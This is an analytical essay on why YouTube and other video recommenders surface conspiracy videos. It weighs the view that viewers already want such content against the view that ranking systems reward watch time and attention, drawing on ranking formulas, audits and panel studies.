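# Why video recommendation systems promote conspiracy content: viewer demand or rewarded attention

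## How video recommendation works and what the dispute is about

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a platform shows each user. On YouTube it fills the home page and the "Up next" panel beside a playing video, and on TikTok it supplies nearly everything people see. Cristos Goodrow, who had spent more than a decade building YouTube's system, wrote in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (September 2021) that recommendations account for more viewing on YouTube than channel subscriptions or search. The system has recommended some conspiracy videos, such as those claiming that NASA staged the moon landing, that aliens built the pyramids, or that a hidden cabal runs the American government.

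People disagree about why video recommendation systems promote conspiracy content. On the demand view, some viewers want this material and the system finds it for them. On the attention view, the system rewards whatever holds attention, whether or not the viewer believes it, values it or would choose it after some thought. On the feedback view, recommendations, creators and viewers' tastes shape one another. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes roughly this last view in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), where he treats "the algorithm pushes people" and "it's just what users do" as a false choice.

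### From billions of videos to a ranked list

Platforms can't evaluate every video for every visitor, so recommenders usually work in two stages. Candidate generation quickly and roughly narrows billions of videos to a few hundred, and ranking then puts them in order.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) described both stages as YouTube ran them. Several algorithms nominate candidates. One matches the topic of the current video, another finds videos often watched with it, and another models the viewer's history as a sequence to predict the next video. The system pools the nominations, scores each one separately with a neural network, and puts the highest-scoring videos at the top.

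By late 2025 YouTube had put a language model into the candidate stage. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which gives every video a short code computed from its content and is trained to give similar codes to videos that people often watch together. The language model takes in a viewer's history, including how many minutes and what fraction of each video the person watched, and generates the codes of videos to propose. It learns from clicked videos in user logs, sampled according to a handcrafted reward for each click.

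Under either version, a candidate video can be on a subject the viewer has never watched, as long as it shares an audience with videos the viewer has seen. Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan who gets jazz videos because other fans of the same tennis videos like jazz. Similarly, a viewer of documentaries on ancient Egypt might get one about alien builders.

Ranking needs a single number for each candidate. The common recipe is a weighted sum of predicted behaviours, the form that Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, analyse:

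$$\text{score}(u,v)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,\hat{y}_j(u,v)$$

Here *u* is the viewer, *v* is the candidate video, and *j* indexes the *k* behaviours that the platform has chosen to predict, such as clicking, liking or watching. *ŷⱼ* is the model's prediction for behaviour *j*, which is a probability if the behaviour either happens or doesn't, and an expected amount if it is measured in minutes. The weight *wⱼ* sets how much that behaviour counts. Milli and colleagues quote a formula for TikTok from leaked documents, in which the behaviours are liking, commenting, playing the video and time spent playing it. The feed code that X (2026) has published predicts fifteen actions and gives a negative weight to blocking, muting or reporting an author.

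In YouTube's 2019 version, Zhao and colleagues combined the predictions by "weighted multiplication" instead of addition, with weights that engineers tuned by hand. If the weights enter as exponents, the two methods differ little, because the logarithm of the score is again a weighted sum.

Most terms in such formulas are forms of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watching, likes, shares and comments. Engagement-based ranking orders items by the engagement the system predicts they will get. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) pooled the knowledge of staff from seven large platforms and several universities. It concluded that most large platforms rank mainly this way, though a full ranking formula often has hundreds of further terms. *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (2026)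 still describes predicting immediate responses, such as clicks and watch time, as the dominant approach in industry.

An invented case shows how much hangs on the weights. Suppose the model makes these predictions for one viewer and two candidates:

| Prediction | Moon-hoax film | Space documentary |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a click | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Expected minutes watched | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability of a four- or five-star rating | 0.03 | 0.08 |

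A system that ranks on clicks alone puts the documentary first, while ranking on minutes watched alone puts the hoax film first. If the score is the expected minutes watched plus *w* times the probability of a high rating, the hoax film leads when *w* is below 14 and the documentary leads when it is above 14. The viewer's tastes are the same in every case. The claim that a recommender merely gives people what they want therefore depends on which behaviours the engineers chose to predict and how they weighted them.

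### What YouTube has rewarded

When YouTube began building recommendations in 2008, it ranked videos by overall popularity and showed everyone much the same page. It later began predicting what each viewer would want, using clicks as the main sign of interest. By 2011 the company knew that clicks were a weak measure. Goodrow describes a viewer looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match who clicks on a promising title, finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match, and clicks through several more videos like it before reaching any tennis. The system counted each of those clicks in the video's favour, even though it wasn't what the viewer was looking for.

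In 2012 YouTube therefore added watch time, the minutes a viewer spends on a video, whatever the reason for watching. Views immediately fell by 20%. People who watch longer videos have time for fewer of them, so the drop doesn't mean that a fifth of earlier clicks were mistakes. But it does show that changing the reward can greatly change recorded behaviour without a change in viewers' tastes. YouTube accepted the loss, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the company later reported a long-term gain in retention, meaning that people kept coming back.

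Watch time is also a flawed measure. Goodrow admits he has spent late nights watching random videos when a language lesson would have been a better use of his time. YouTube responded by measuring "valued watch time", the time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five. The company surveys some viewers about a video they have watched and asks why they rated it high or low. Few people answer, so it trains a model on the responses to predict everyone else's ratings, and keeps some responses out of the training to check the predictions.

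For most viewings, then, the rating is a prediction, and its accuracy is uncertain. One unnamed platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models of this kind typically reach a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they explain about 4% of the variation. YouTube's models may do better. Platforms have plenty of data on clicks and minutes watched but few considered answers from viewers. Milli and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the best weight on a behaviour rises with how closely it tracks what the user values and falls with the noise in predicting it. A platform can therefore have a sound statistical reason to rely on clicks and watch time, even though they are cruder measures of what users value.

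YouTube's recent statements emphasise viewer satisfaction. In an interview reported in Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025* (2025), Todd Beaupré, who directs growth and discovery at YouTube, said that clicks and watch time still matter but that the company also tries to learn how viewers feel about the time they spend. In 2026 YouTube's help page for creators listed two goals, helping each viewer find videos they want to watch and maximising long-term satisfaction, and said that "the algorithm follows the audience". YouTube's page for viewers listed watch and search history, subscriptions, likes, dislikes, "not interested" clicks and surveys among the main signals. The home page relies mainly on watch history, while Up next relies mainly on the video being played. YouTube's *Recommendations* page adds that the company considers a channel's reputation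 and quality and uses outside evaluators.

None of this establishes how much weight YouTube gives star ratings relative to watch time. Narayanan, working from public sources in 2023, identified expected watch time as YouTube's primary objective, while YouTube describes it as one signal among several. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports an attempt to infer what YouTube's ranking uses from its recommendation lists. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, YouTube's ordering scored 0.70 for how highly it placed the video that the person went on to watch, but only 0.51 for a near-identical candidate. Similarity of subject is therefore a small part of what the ranking uses. Outsiders cannot observe what else goes into it, and even the 0.70 is ambiguous, because people tend to click on whatever is high in the list.

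### What counts as a conspiracy video

A conspiracy video, for present purposes, is one whose main claim explains events by a secret plot of powerful people, without adequate evidence. Turning that into labels takes finer criteria. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, trained a classifier on videos whose underlying thesis, by and large, met four of them:

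1. It explains events as secret plots by powerful forces, where others would see open activity or accident.
2. It goes against scientific consensus.
3. It rests on information supposedly obtained through privileged access, in place of evidence.
4. It is unfalsifiable, so that no finding could count against it.

A preacher might explain an earthquake as the fulfilment of a biblical prophecy that the world is about to end. This claim goes against scientific consensus, relies on revelation, and need not be refuted by a predicted date passing, but it doesn't involve a plot. APreacher who also claimed that world leaders secretly worship Satan would be alleging one. Faddoul and colleagues found both sorts of video in a single cluster, "prophecies and online cults", which made up about 19% of all the conspiratorial recommendations they identified. They stress that most religious content on YouTube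 falls outside this cluster. A researcher who counted only videos alleging a plot would get a noticeably lower total from the same recorded recommendations, and would have no obvious way to decide which videos in the cluster to exclude.

Their classifier also introduces errors. When it flagged a video as conspiratorial, a human annotator agreed 78% of the time, and it caught 86% of the videos the annotator considered conspiratorial. Nearly two thirds of its final weight came from viewers' comments, based on their wording and on scores for traits such as toxicity. The label therefore reflects the audience as well as the video, which makes it harder to use as evidence of whether the audience or the system is responsible.

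Satire makes conspiracy videos harder to classify. A parody of a moon-hoax film can meet all four criteria if taken literally, and *A Survey of Information Disorder on Video-Sharing Platforms* (Li, Ai and Hassan, 2025) notes that detection models handle irony badly. The survey lists public datasets from 296 studies of misleading video, and only five of these datasets have been used in more than one study, so two estimates of the share of conspiracy videos will often rely on different labels.

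YouTube uses a different category, "borderline content," for videos that come close to breaking its rules without doing so. It has demoted these videos in recommendations since 2019. Goodrow's examples are a video claiming that the moon landing was faked and one claiming that orange juice cures cancer. Only the first necessarily involves a conspiracy. A conspiracy video that breaks the rules isn't borderline, and YouTube may remove it. The company's figures on borderline content and researchers' figures on conspiracy videos therefore cover overlapping but different sets of videos.

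### Amplified compared with what?

Amplification is the extra exposure a recommender gives to content, measured against a stated baseline. The term has no definite meaning without a baseline, and choosing a different one can reverse the conclusion about whether a recommender amplifies conspiracy content.

The most familiar baseline is a chronological feed, which shows the newest items from accounts a person follows. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram tried one on some users in 2020, the share of "untrustworthy" items those users saw rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Compared with this baseline, the ordinary ranking had reduced the share of such material. But the ordinary ranking already included penalties for low quality, so the comparison is weak evidence about engagement-based ranking by itself. The users also spent 20% less time on Facebook and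 10% less on Instagram. If the number of items they saw fell in proportion, their total exposure to untrustworthy items rose by roughly 36% and 8%. Narayanan also notes that date order is itself a simple algorithm with its own biases. It is an odd baseline for YouTube, because a viewer's subscriptions partly reflect earlier recommendations.

Another baseline is what the viewer would have chosen without recommendations, through search, links and subscriptions. This comes closest to what people mean when they ask whether the system pushes viewers toward certain content. Researchers can't observe those hypothetical choices, so they have to estimate them, and past recommendations may have partly shaped what a viewer now chooses unaided.

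Researchers can also compare a recommender with one that has a different objective. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* compares Twitter's engagement-based timeline with a ranking by stated preferences, the preferences people report when asked. The alternative contained less material that was angry, partisan or hostile, though it may also have strengthened echo chambers. The study examined tweets, mainly for their political content, so the size of any similar gap for conspiracy videos would have to be measured separately.

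Suppose 6% of the videos recommended to a viewer are conspiracy videos. The share would have been 8% if she had seen her subscriptions in date order, 6% if she had browsed on her own, and 2% if the videos had been ranked by predicted star ratings. The recommender has therefore cut her exposure by a quarter compared with subscriptions, left it unchanged compared with browsing, and tripled it compared with star ratings. A defender and a critic of YouTube could each cite one of these true comparisons in good faith.

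### Four things "demand" can mean

"Viewers want it" is also imprecise. At minimum, it means that people click and watch. This is revealed preference, a preference inferred from what a person does, which platforms record in bulk. The phrase can also mean that people enjoy what they watch, which a like or a star rating captures fairly well. Watching and enjoyment differ often enough that Zhao and colleagues gave YouTube's ranker separate objectives for engagement and satisfaction, reasoning that a user can click on an item and end up not liking it.

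Believing a video is different from watching or enjoying it. Friends may watch a flat-Earth film to the end, laugh throughout and rate it highly without believing any of it, while a worried parent may believe a video about vaccines and hate every minute. None of the fifteen actions in X's published formula measures belief, and it is hard to see what recorded action could.

The last kind of preference is reflective preference, which is what a person would want to be shown after thinking about it. Milli and colleagues define an item's true value this way and contrast it with immediate, automatic preference. Narayanan gives the example of a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and lingers on an angry video that they later regret watching. YouTube's star ratings fall between enjoyment and reflection. Viewers make a judgement, but only about a single video they have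 already watched, and a person can give five stars to each of ten videos and still regret the time spent watching them. Reflection also doesn't guarantee good information. Goodrow admits that someone may report being very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat.

Some researchers have tried to infer value from behaviour instead of equating the two. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) describes a system on Twitter that learned from millions of users how strongly different behaviours indicated that a user did or did not value a tweet. The system still relied on a click as a proxy for value, since it took a click on "See less often" as a sign that the user did not value the tweet.

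### What each view predicts

Both views predict that the system will recommend more conspiracy videos to people who watch them. This correlation is the easiest evidence to find, but it can't show which view is right. The two views make different predictions about who else will get these recommendations and what will happen when the system changes.

If the demand view is right, platforms should recommend conspiracy videos mainly to people who already seek them out by searching for them, subscribing to their makers or following links from other sites. New accounts and viewers with no such history should see few of them. People who watch the videos should mostly rate them well and stand by the choice later. Amplification, measured against what people would choose without recommendations, should be close to zero. If a platform stops recommending the videos, their audience should find them by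 other means, so total viewing should not fall much.

The attention view starts from the platforms' business model. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, platforms tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers. If that drives the recommendations, conspiracy videos should also reach people who never sought them, wherever the model predicts that they will keep watching. People should watch these videos for longer than their ratings would suggest, and some should regret the time. If a platform gives less weight to minutes watched and more to ratings, conspiracy recommendations should fall even though viewers' tastes haven't changed, and few viewers should search for the missing videos. The system should also recommend clearly more conspiracy content than one with a different objective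 would, even where it recommends no more than viewers would choose on their own.

The attention view allows that some people want the videos. Committed believers watch them, enjoy them, believe them and would choose them again, so a system that rewards attention serves these viewers well, and their viewing records fit either account. The cases that help distinguish the accounts are people who watch but may not enjoy the videos, believe them or choose them again, such as viewers who are curious, amused, sleepless or half-persuaded. A platform that logs only clicks and minutes watched cannot distinguish these viewers from believers.

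## The view that viewers want conspiracy content

People who hold the demand view argue that viewers already want conspiracy content and that the recommender only helps them find it faster. They often begin with history. Father Coughlin, an antisemitic priest, was among the first nationally syndicated hosts of American political talk radio, and his listeners found him without a recommender system. *Right-Wing YouTube* (Munger and Phillips, 2022) treats YouTube as the latest of several new media that conservatives and the far right have tried to exploit. Homa Hosseinmardi, who led the best-known study on this side, says in *What big data reveals about online extremism* (2021) that "the platforms are reflections of big problems in society", though she doesn't claim they are blameless.

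Most of the evidence for this view concerns far-right or "radical" political channels. Some of these channels promote conspiracy theories, but most of the studies below would not cover a non-political conspiracy channel, such as one about a flat Earth.

### How the audience arrives

Defenders of this view describe the audience as small and committed. Munger and Phillips counted comments per view on right-wing channels and found that comment sections on the most extreme channels stayed busy even as views fell. The viewers who stayed seem to have come for each other's company as well as the videos.

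Subscribers are the clearest case of demand, since they have chosen to follow a channel. Annie Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that YouTube recommended harmful videos mainly to people who already subscribed to channels with such videos, according to a summary by Ballard (2023) in *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix its Extremism Problem*. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* points out that this finding leaves open whether recommendations first led subscribers to those channels.

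Searches are harder to interpret. Munger and Phillips collected the 100 most-viewed results for several search terms in each month from 2008 to 2018. At the peak in 2016, right-wing channels supplied ten of the 100 results for "feminism" and mainstream news channels supplied five. Someone who searched for that word chose the subject but may not have wanted videos hostile to it. Sorting by views also gives different results from those YouTube would have shown. Horta Ribeiro (2019), in *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"*, doubts that YouTube's current search tool reproduces past results at all.

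Views that come through links on other websites are better evidence of demand, because the viewer was reading about the subject before YouTube suggested anything.

### The revealed-preference argument

Underneath the demand view is an argument that economists use about consumers in general. Applied to a conspiracy video, it runs like this:

1. A viewer has a set of things she could do next, including the recommended videos, a search, a channel she subscribes to, and closing the app.
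2. She picks the conspiracy video and keeps watching.
3. She therefore prefers it to everything else in the set.
4. The recommender learned to offer the video from choices like hers, made by her and by people with similar histories.
5. It therefore offers the video because such viewers prefer it, and withholding it would leave them with something they like less.

In symbols, the viewer picks

$$v^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in A}\ \mathbb{E}\left[u(a)\mid I\right]$$

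where *A* is the set of options, *I* is what she knows about them when she chooses, and *u(a)* is how much she values option *a*. An observer sees only *v\**, the video she picked. To work back from that to *u*, the observer has to assume something about each of the other terms.

The set *A* has to contain real alternatives. Nominally it holds hundreds of millions of videos, but most people choose from what is on the screen. In his later book *The YouTube Apparatus*, Munger (2024) accepts that a video's presence on the home page or in the sidebar makes a click much more likely. If a viewer's screen shows three moon-hoax films and no space documentary, picking a hoax film shows only that she prefers it to the other items there and to the bother of searching. A defender can answer that a search takes seconds, so anyone who wanted the documentary would find it. That seems right for people with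 strong preferences, but people with weak ones leave most of the decision to the ranking.

The viewer also needs adequate information. When she clicks, she can see a title, a channel name, a thumbnail and a view count, and Munger describes creators competing to make the titles and thumbnails as enticing as they can. Munger and Phillips reply that people stop watching when they feel deceived or bored, which makes minutes watched better evidence than a click. But after forty minutes of a hoax film, a viewer will know whether it is entertaining and may still not know that it is false, and she might value it less if she did.

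The third assumption is that her tastes are stable. If one video about a hidden cabal makes the next more appealing, *u* depends on what the system showed her earlier. Her choice still reveals a preference, but that preference results partly from the recommendations it is supposed to explain.

Finally, the choice has to reflect her interests. One of Munger's own examples is an extreme case where it doesn't. He discusses channels that mass-produce automated videos for toddlers, and observes that a very young child's touch on a thumbnail counts as audience demand, just as anyone else's does. Adults choose with more judgement, though Goodrow's late nights of random videos suggest that the difference is one of degree.

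The first three assumptions are enough to explain why the system recommends conspiracy videos. The fourth is needed to conclude that the system therefore serves its viewers well. Ballard accepts much of the demand view's evidence but rejects that conclusion. He argues that if YouTube now promotes conspiracy videos only to people who already follow them, it is showing them to the people most likely to believe them and earning money from it.

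### What the argument predicts when its assumptions hold

In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) simulated something close to this argument. They wanted to reconcile two sets of findings. Automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations tend to end up among more extreme videos, yet records of real people's browsing suggest that recommendations are not the main route to such material.

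Their model has 600 users and 600 items, divided among five political topics from far left to far right. A few users value the extreme topics highly and the rest hardly at all. The recommender knows only who has consumed what, and offers each user 20 items favoured by the ten users with the most similar histories. User *i* then picks item *j* from the recommended set *R* with probability

$$P_i(j)=\frac{m_{ij}}{\sum_{k\in R} m_{ik}}$$

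where *m* is the item's value to that user. Suppose 3 of the 20 items are far-right videos worth 0.1 each to a centrist, and the other 17 are worth 1 each. An automated account that clicks at random will choose a far-right video 15% of the time. The centrist will choose one 0.3/17.3 of the time, or about 1.7%.

In the simulation, users who started from one far-right item and then clicked at random saw the far-right share of their recommendations rise from about 13% to about 17% over 20 steps. When users chose by value instead, the recommender reduced their consumption of extreme content, and never increased it, compared with choosing from the whole catalogue without a recommender. This result depends on how few people value a topic, not on how extreme the topic is, so videos on Japanese carpentry might behave the same way.

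Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare the model to an existence proof, since they ran it with a single set of parameters to show that one simple mechanism could produce both findings. The model also assumes that tastes stay fixed and that value determines every choice. The demand view is therefore compatible with the audits, provided that real viewers resemble the simulated ones.

### Munger and Phillips on supply and demand

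The political scientists Munger and Phillips dispute what the 2019 draft of their paper called the "Zombie Bite" theory, in which YouTube's algorithm infects ordinary people with far-right ideas. They see it as a revival of the "hypodermic needle" model of the 1930s and 1940s, which held that media inject beliefs into a passive public and which later research discredited. They prefer the "active audience" theory that Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson developed for cable television, where many people who were given more channels chose to watch much less news.

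As an alternative, Munger and Phillips treat political YouTube as a market. On the supply side, one person with a laptop can make an hour of video in an hour and earn a living from a modest number of devoted fans. On the demand side, they point to unemployment, loneliness and distrust of institutions, and to people who would never read political commentary but will listen to it through headphones at work. In this account, the recommender is one platform feature among several, and it helps match the two sides.

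This account explains why viewers can appear to radicalise. For example, on a scale of political views from 0 to 10, a man's "ideal point", the position he most likes to hear, might be 9. If the most extreme programme available is at 6, he watches that. When someone starts a channel at 9, he switches to it. His viewing record shifts three points towards the extreme, although his tastes haven't changed.

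Munger and Phillips looked for evidence of this in 35 right-wing channels, which they sorted into Conservatives, the "Alt-Lite" and the "Alt-Right". The Alt-Right comes closest to conspiracy content because it widely endorses the "white genocide" theory that governments are deliberately lowering white birth rates. Views of Alt-Lite and Alt-Right videos rose from 2013 to 2016 and fell steeply from the middle of 2017, even though the channels were uploading more. Conservative channels kept growing or levelled off. YouTube didn't begin demoting borderline content until January 2019, so that policy can't have caused the fall. Munger and Phillips suggest that far-right channels had temporarily picked up conservative viewers who had little else to watch, and lost them once channels closer to their views appeared.

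Munger and Phillips offer this as a hypothesis, and they concede that an earlier, unannounced change to the recommender may have hurt far-right channels in particular. In response to the draft, Horta Ribeiro pointed out that YouTube had banned the first, third and fifth most-viewed Alt-Right channels in his own sample, so bans might explain some of the decline. When Munger and Phillips collected the figures again in May 2020, older Conservative videos had gained so many views that the original trends were hard to see. The 2017 peak gives the demand view some support, but I don't think it is enough evidence on its own.

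Horta Ribeiro and his colleagues had found that many people who commented on Alt-Right videos had earlier commented on milder channels. His larger objection was that a hidden stock of white supremacists finding their favourite material would not produce this migration. The example of the man with an ideal point of 9 shows that it could, if the extreme channels arrived late. Munger and Phillips have more trouble explaining people who began with mild channels when extreme ones were already plentiful, and moved across only after months of watching. Slow discovery might explain some of these cases, but so would a change in taste.

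More recent evidence is similarly ambiguous. Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, and obtained their YouTube histories for the year between. They compared 52 people who had become markedly more willing to support illegal or violent action for their causes with 286 whose attitudes had stayed roughly stable. For the first group, shifts in angry, power-related and out-group language in their favoured channels' videos helped to predict shifts in what they watched a few days later. Anger was the only one of these for which shifts in viewing also helped to predict shifts in production.

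That seems to count against a simple demand account, in which creators follow the audience. It is less of a problem for Munger and Phillips, who expect viewing to follow supply wherever a latent appetite exists. The statistical evidence is also weak. Chandio and Nithyanand report 24 such tests, of which 6 are significant, and for each test they report the time lag that gave the strongest result, which increases false positives. The tests show only that one series helps predict another, and a major news event could affect both.

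Munger has since moved close to the feedback view. In 2024 he still rejected the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations draw people step by step into extremism, but he described audiences and creators as radicalising each other. He discusses Caleb, a young man whose radicalisation the *New York Times* traced to a recommended video by a right-wing YouTuber. Munger predicts that little would have changed if Caleb had gone to that creator's page after the first video and watched everything there. This is plausible for the later videos, but the recommender had supplied the first one. Munger answers that the creator was popular enough for Caleb to have come across him anyway.

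### The 2021 panel study

The most substantial evidence for the demand view comes from Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*. They had the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019, covering YouTube and the rest of the web. To measure radical content, they sorted political channels into six groups: far left, left, centre, right, far right, and "anti-woke", meaning opposed to progressive political and intellectual agendas. Every video took its channel's label, so a far-right channel's cooking video would count as far-right content, and a conspiracy video from an unlabelled channel would not count.

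Over the four years, mainstream and largely centrist channels dominated news viewing. The far-right audience was more engaged than average but remained a small and stable share of news viewers. The anti-woke audience, which had also worried critics of YouTube, grew steadily, but Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no clear evidence that anti-woke channels led viewers to the far right.

The researchers then looked within sessions, meaning unbroken periods of viewing. If recommendations lead people toward extremes, far-right videos should make up more of the viewing as a session goes on. They found no such rise. Many far-right views also began with a link from another website. However, the study counted arrivals from YouTube's home page separately from arrivals from another video. The home page is also full of recommendations, so counting only video-to-video arrivals understates the recommender's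 part.

People who watched far-right and anti-woke YouTube channels also tended to visit far-right websites. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that political viewing on YouTube reflects preferences that people carry across the internet. That inference is weaker if YouTube can track their other browsing. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) sets out to test whether visits to news sites that include Google services change what YouTube recommends. If they do, a reader of far-right sites may get far-right videos without looking for them on YouTube. The reader's preference would still have come first, as the demand view says, but the recommender would have carried it over to YouTube.

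The study is now dated. Its records end in 2019, before YouTube put a language model into candidate generation, and they leave out phones, which by Google's figures already accounted for 60% of YouTube viewing in January 2018. Its main successor, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024), reports an experiment that compared real users' viewing with that of bots that copied their histories and then followed only recommendations.

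### What viewing records leave out

The main objection to all such studies is that watch histories don't include what the system offered people. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* gives the example of a user who starts watching more right-wing videos. The user's history would look the same whether YouTube recommended more of those videos or offered a varied selection from which the user kept picking the right-wing ones.

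Defenders reply that rising exposure should still show up in what people watch. Suppose conspiracy videos go from 5% to 10% of a viewer's recommendations. If she chooses among recommendations as she did before, the conspiracy share of what she watches from them should about double. A large panel that shows no such increase late in sessions is therefore real evidence against the claim that recommendations pull viewers strongly toward extremes.

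The reply assumes that she clicks on conspiracy videos at the same rate as before. If she becomes half as likely to click on each one, her exposure doubles but her viewing stays flat. This is roughly what happens in the amplification model when a user has little interest in niche content. In that case the recommender isn't driving what she watches, but this doesn't explain why it offered her twice as many conspiracy videos. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* provides some evidence that exposure rises in this way. It found that "problematic" channels, a category that includes conspiracy and QAnon channels, supplied a growing share of recommendations deeper into a trail of videos, though the share never exceeded 2.5%.

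Averages can also hide an effect on a minority of viewers. In the study that Brookings describes, 527 people followed recommendations for 20 steps in the autumn of 2020, always clicking the video at a preassigned position in the list. Fourteen of them, about 3%, ended up with recommendations that were both narrow and extreme. An effect on so few people could easily be missed in a panel's average, but on a platform of YouTube's size it would still reach a great many viewers.

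### What would refute the view

A decisive test would start with people who have never searched for conspiracy videos, subscribed to a channel that makes them, or read similar material on other sites. A platform would recommend more conspiracy videos to a randomly chosen half of them. If the demand view is right, most of that half would ignore the extra recommendations. A large increase in viewing would show that the platform's choice of what to display caused much of it. If the increase persisted after the recommendations went back to normal, with people now searching for the videos themselves, the assumption that tastes are stable would also be wrong.

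Ordinary browsing records would also count heavily against the view if they showed that most new viewers of conspiracy channels arrived through recommendations beside unrelated videos, with no earlier sign of interest on YouTube or elsewhere.

A defender of the demand view could answer any of these results by saying that the recommendations uncovered a taste viewers already had. But if every video watched counts as proof of an existing taste, no finding could refute the claim. To make it testable, defenders have to specify in advance what would count as signs of demand, and those signs have to appear before the first recommendation.

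## The view that the system rewards attention, whatever the viewer believes

Suppose a viewer has shown no sign of wanting conspiracy videos. She is watching a plumbing tutorial when YouTube recommends a film about a plot to poison the water supply, and she watches twelve minutes of it. The film may convince her, or she may find it funny or appalling, or only want to know how it ends. YouTube records twelve minutes of viewing in every case, and its ranking model learns to recommend the film to people like her.

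On the attention view, conspiracy videos spread because the system rewards videos that attract attention. A surprising or alarming video can be recommended over others even if few viewers believe it or are glad they watched it. The view doesn't require that YouTube's engineers wanted to promote conspiracy theories.

### Why surprise and alarm might win

People pay more attention to negative information than to positive information, and believe it more readily, because ignoring a real threat can be catastrophic. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, draws on this finding from psychology and adds that a model trained on behaviour predicts fast emotional reactions more easily than considered judgements, because they are more frequent and differ less from person to person. Its recommendations then lean towards whatever provokes such reactions.

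Lerman offers a framework and a research agenda but no new measurements of conspiracy videos. Her argument also makes attention and belief harder to separate, because if alarming claims are easier to believe, some people who start watching out of fear will end up convinced.

Conspiracy videos may have another advantage because their makers can invent things. Someone making a film that calls the moon landing a hoax can use all the real events available to a documentary maker and also invent others, such as the murder of a witness, which gives them more ways to make the film gripping. This advantage shrinks if viewers notice the inventions and leave.

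Data from Facebook fit the general pattern. Nieman Lab reported that NewsWhip, a company that tracks social media, found that articles on abortion, religion and guns were doing well there in 2019 and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages. But readers may have liked the articles and been angry only at the events they described, and Nieman Lab acknowledged that the same stories might have done well without help from Facebook's ranking.

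### Chaslot, Tufekci and the early evidence

Guillaume Chaslot, a French programmer with a doctorate in artificial intelligence, did much to publicise this argument. He worked on YouTube's recommendations in 2010 and 2011, and wrote in WIRED's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube’s Feedback Loop* that one of his main tasks was to increase the time people spent on the site. In Media Matters' *How YouTube facilitates right-wing radicalization*, he said his former colleagues assumed that maximising watch time would be neutral. He thought it favoured extremists because more extreme content is more engaging.

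Google fired Chaslot in 2013, citing his performance. He says he was fired for pushing for more varied recommendations. He left before YouTube began using neural networks to recommend videos and rewarding viewer satisfaction. He knew what the engineers had been aiming for, but he had to test the later system from outside.

In the summer of 2016 he wrote a program to do that. Paul Lewis described it in a 2018 *Guardian* investigation, which VideoNuze republished. The program searched for a phrase, opened one of the results and followed the "Up next" suggestions through several layers. It repeated this thousands of times with no viewing history. When it searched for "who is Michelle Obama?", most of the recommended videos said that she is a man. More than 80% of the recommended videos about the pope described him as "evil", "satanic" or "the anti-Christ". According to Responsible Intelligent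 Systems' *Youtube and alternative facts* (2017), 70% of the videos recommended after one on climate change called it a hoax.

These figures don't describe what a typical viewer saw. Chaslot picked the topics and search terms by hand, as MIT Technology Review (2018) pointed out. His figures also depend on what people had uploaded. YouTube says that far more videos claim the Earth is flat than claim it is round, presumably because few people see any need to argue that it is round. A system that picked at random among videos on the subject would therefore recommend mostly flat-Earth ones, even if it didn't reward attention.

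Chaslot also gave Lewis a database of more than 8,000 videos that YouTube had recommended before the 2016 American election, after equal numbers of searches for "Trump" and "Clinton". Lewis and a colleague watched 1,000 of the most recommended. They judged that 551 helped Donald Trump, 92 helped Hillary Clinton, and the rest were neutral or irrelevant. Many of the anti-Clinton videos were conspiratorial, and some linked her to murders or satanic cults. YouTube replied that its recommendations reflected what people searched for, how many videos were available and what people chose to watch. This explanation adds supply to the demand view, and Chaslot's data can't rule it out.

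Lewis did obtain some evidence about real viewers. Gary Franchi, who ran the Next News Network channel, shared private traffic figures for several of his videos. Recommendations were the largest source of traffic for all but one of them, including a video with a fabricated rape allegation against Bill Clinton that drew 2.4 million views in a month. But this may have been normal for YouTube, where recommendations accounted for 70% of all watch time in 2016, according to a 2020 *WIRED* feature.

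A video's view count doesn't show how often YouTube recommended it. Chaslot asked whether a video with 2.5 million views had been recommended 50 million times, or only 500,000 times, with most viewers finding it by other means, such as sharing. At 50 million recommendations, at most one in twenty led to a view, which would mean YouTube had promoted the video heavily to people who mostly declined it. Only YouTube had the figures to determine which had happened.

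*YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018), by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, is the best-known version of this argument. Tufekci recalls that after she watched Trump rallies for an article, autoplay began showing her white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened a new account, watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders instead, and soon got videos that blamed the American government for the attacks of 11 September 2001. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

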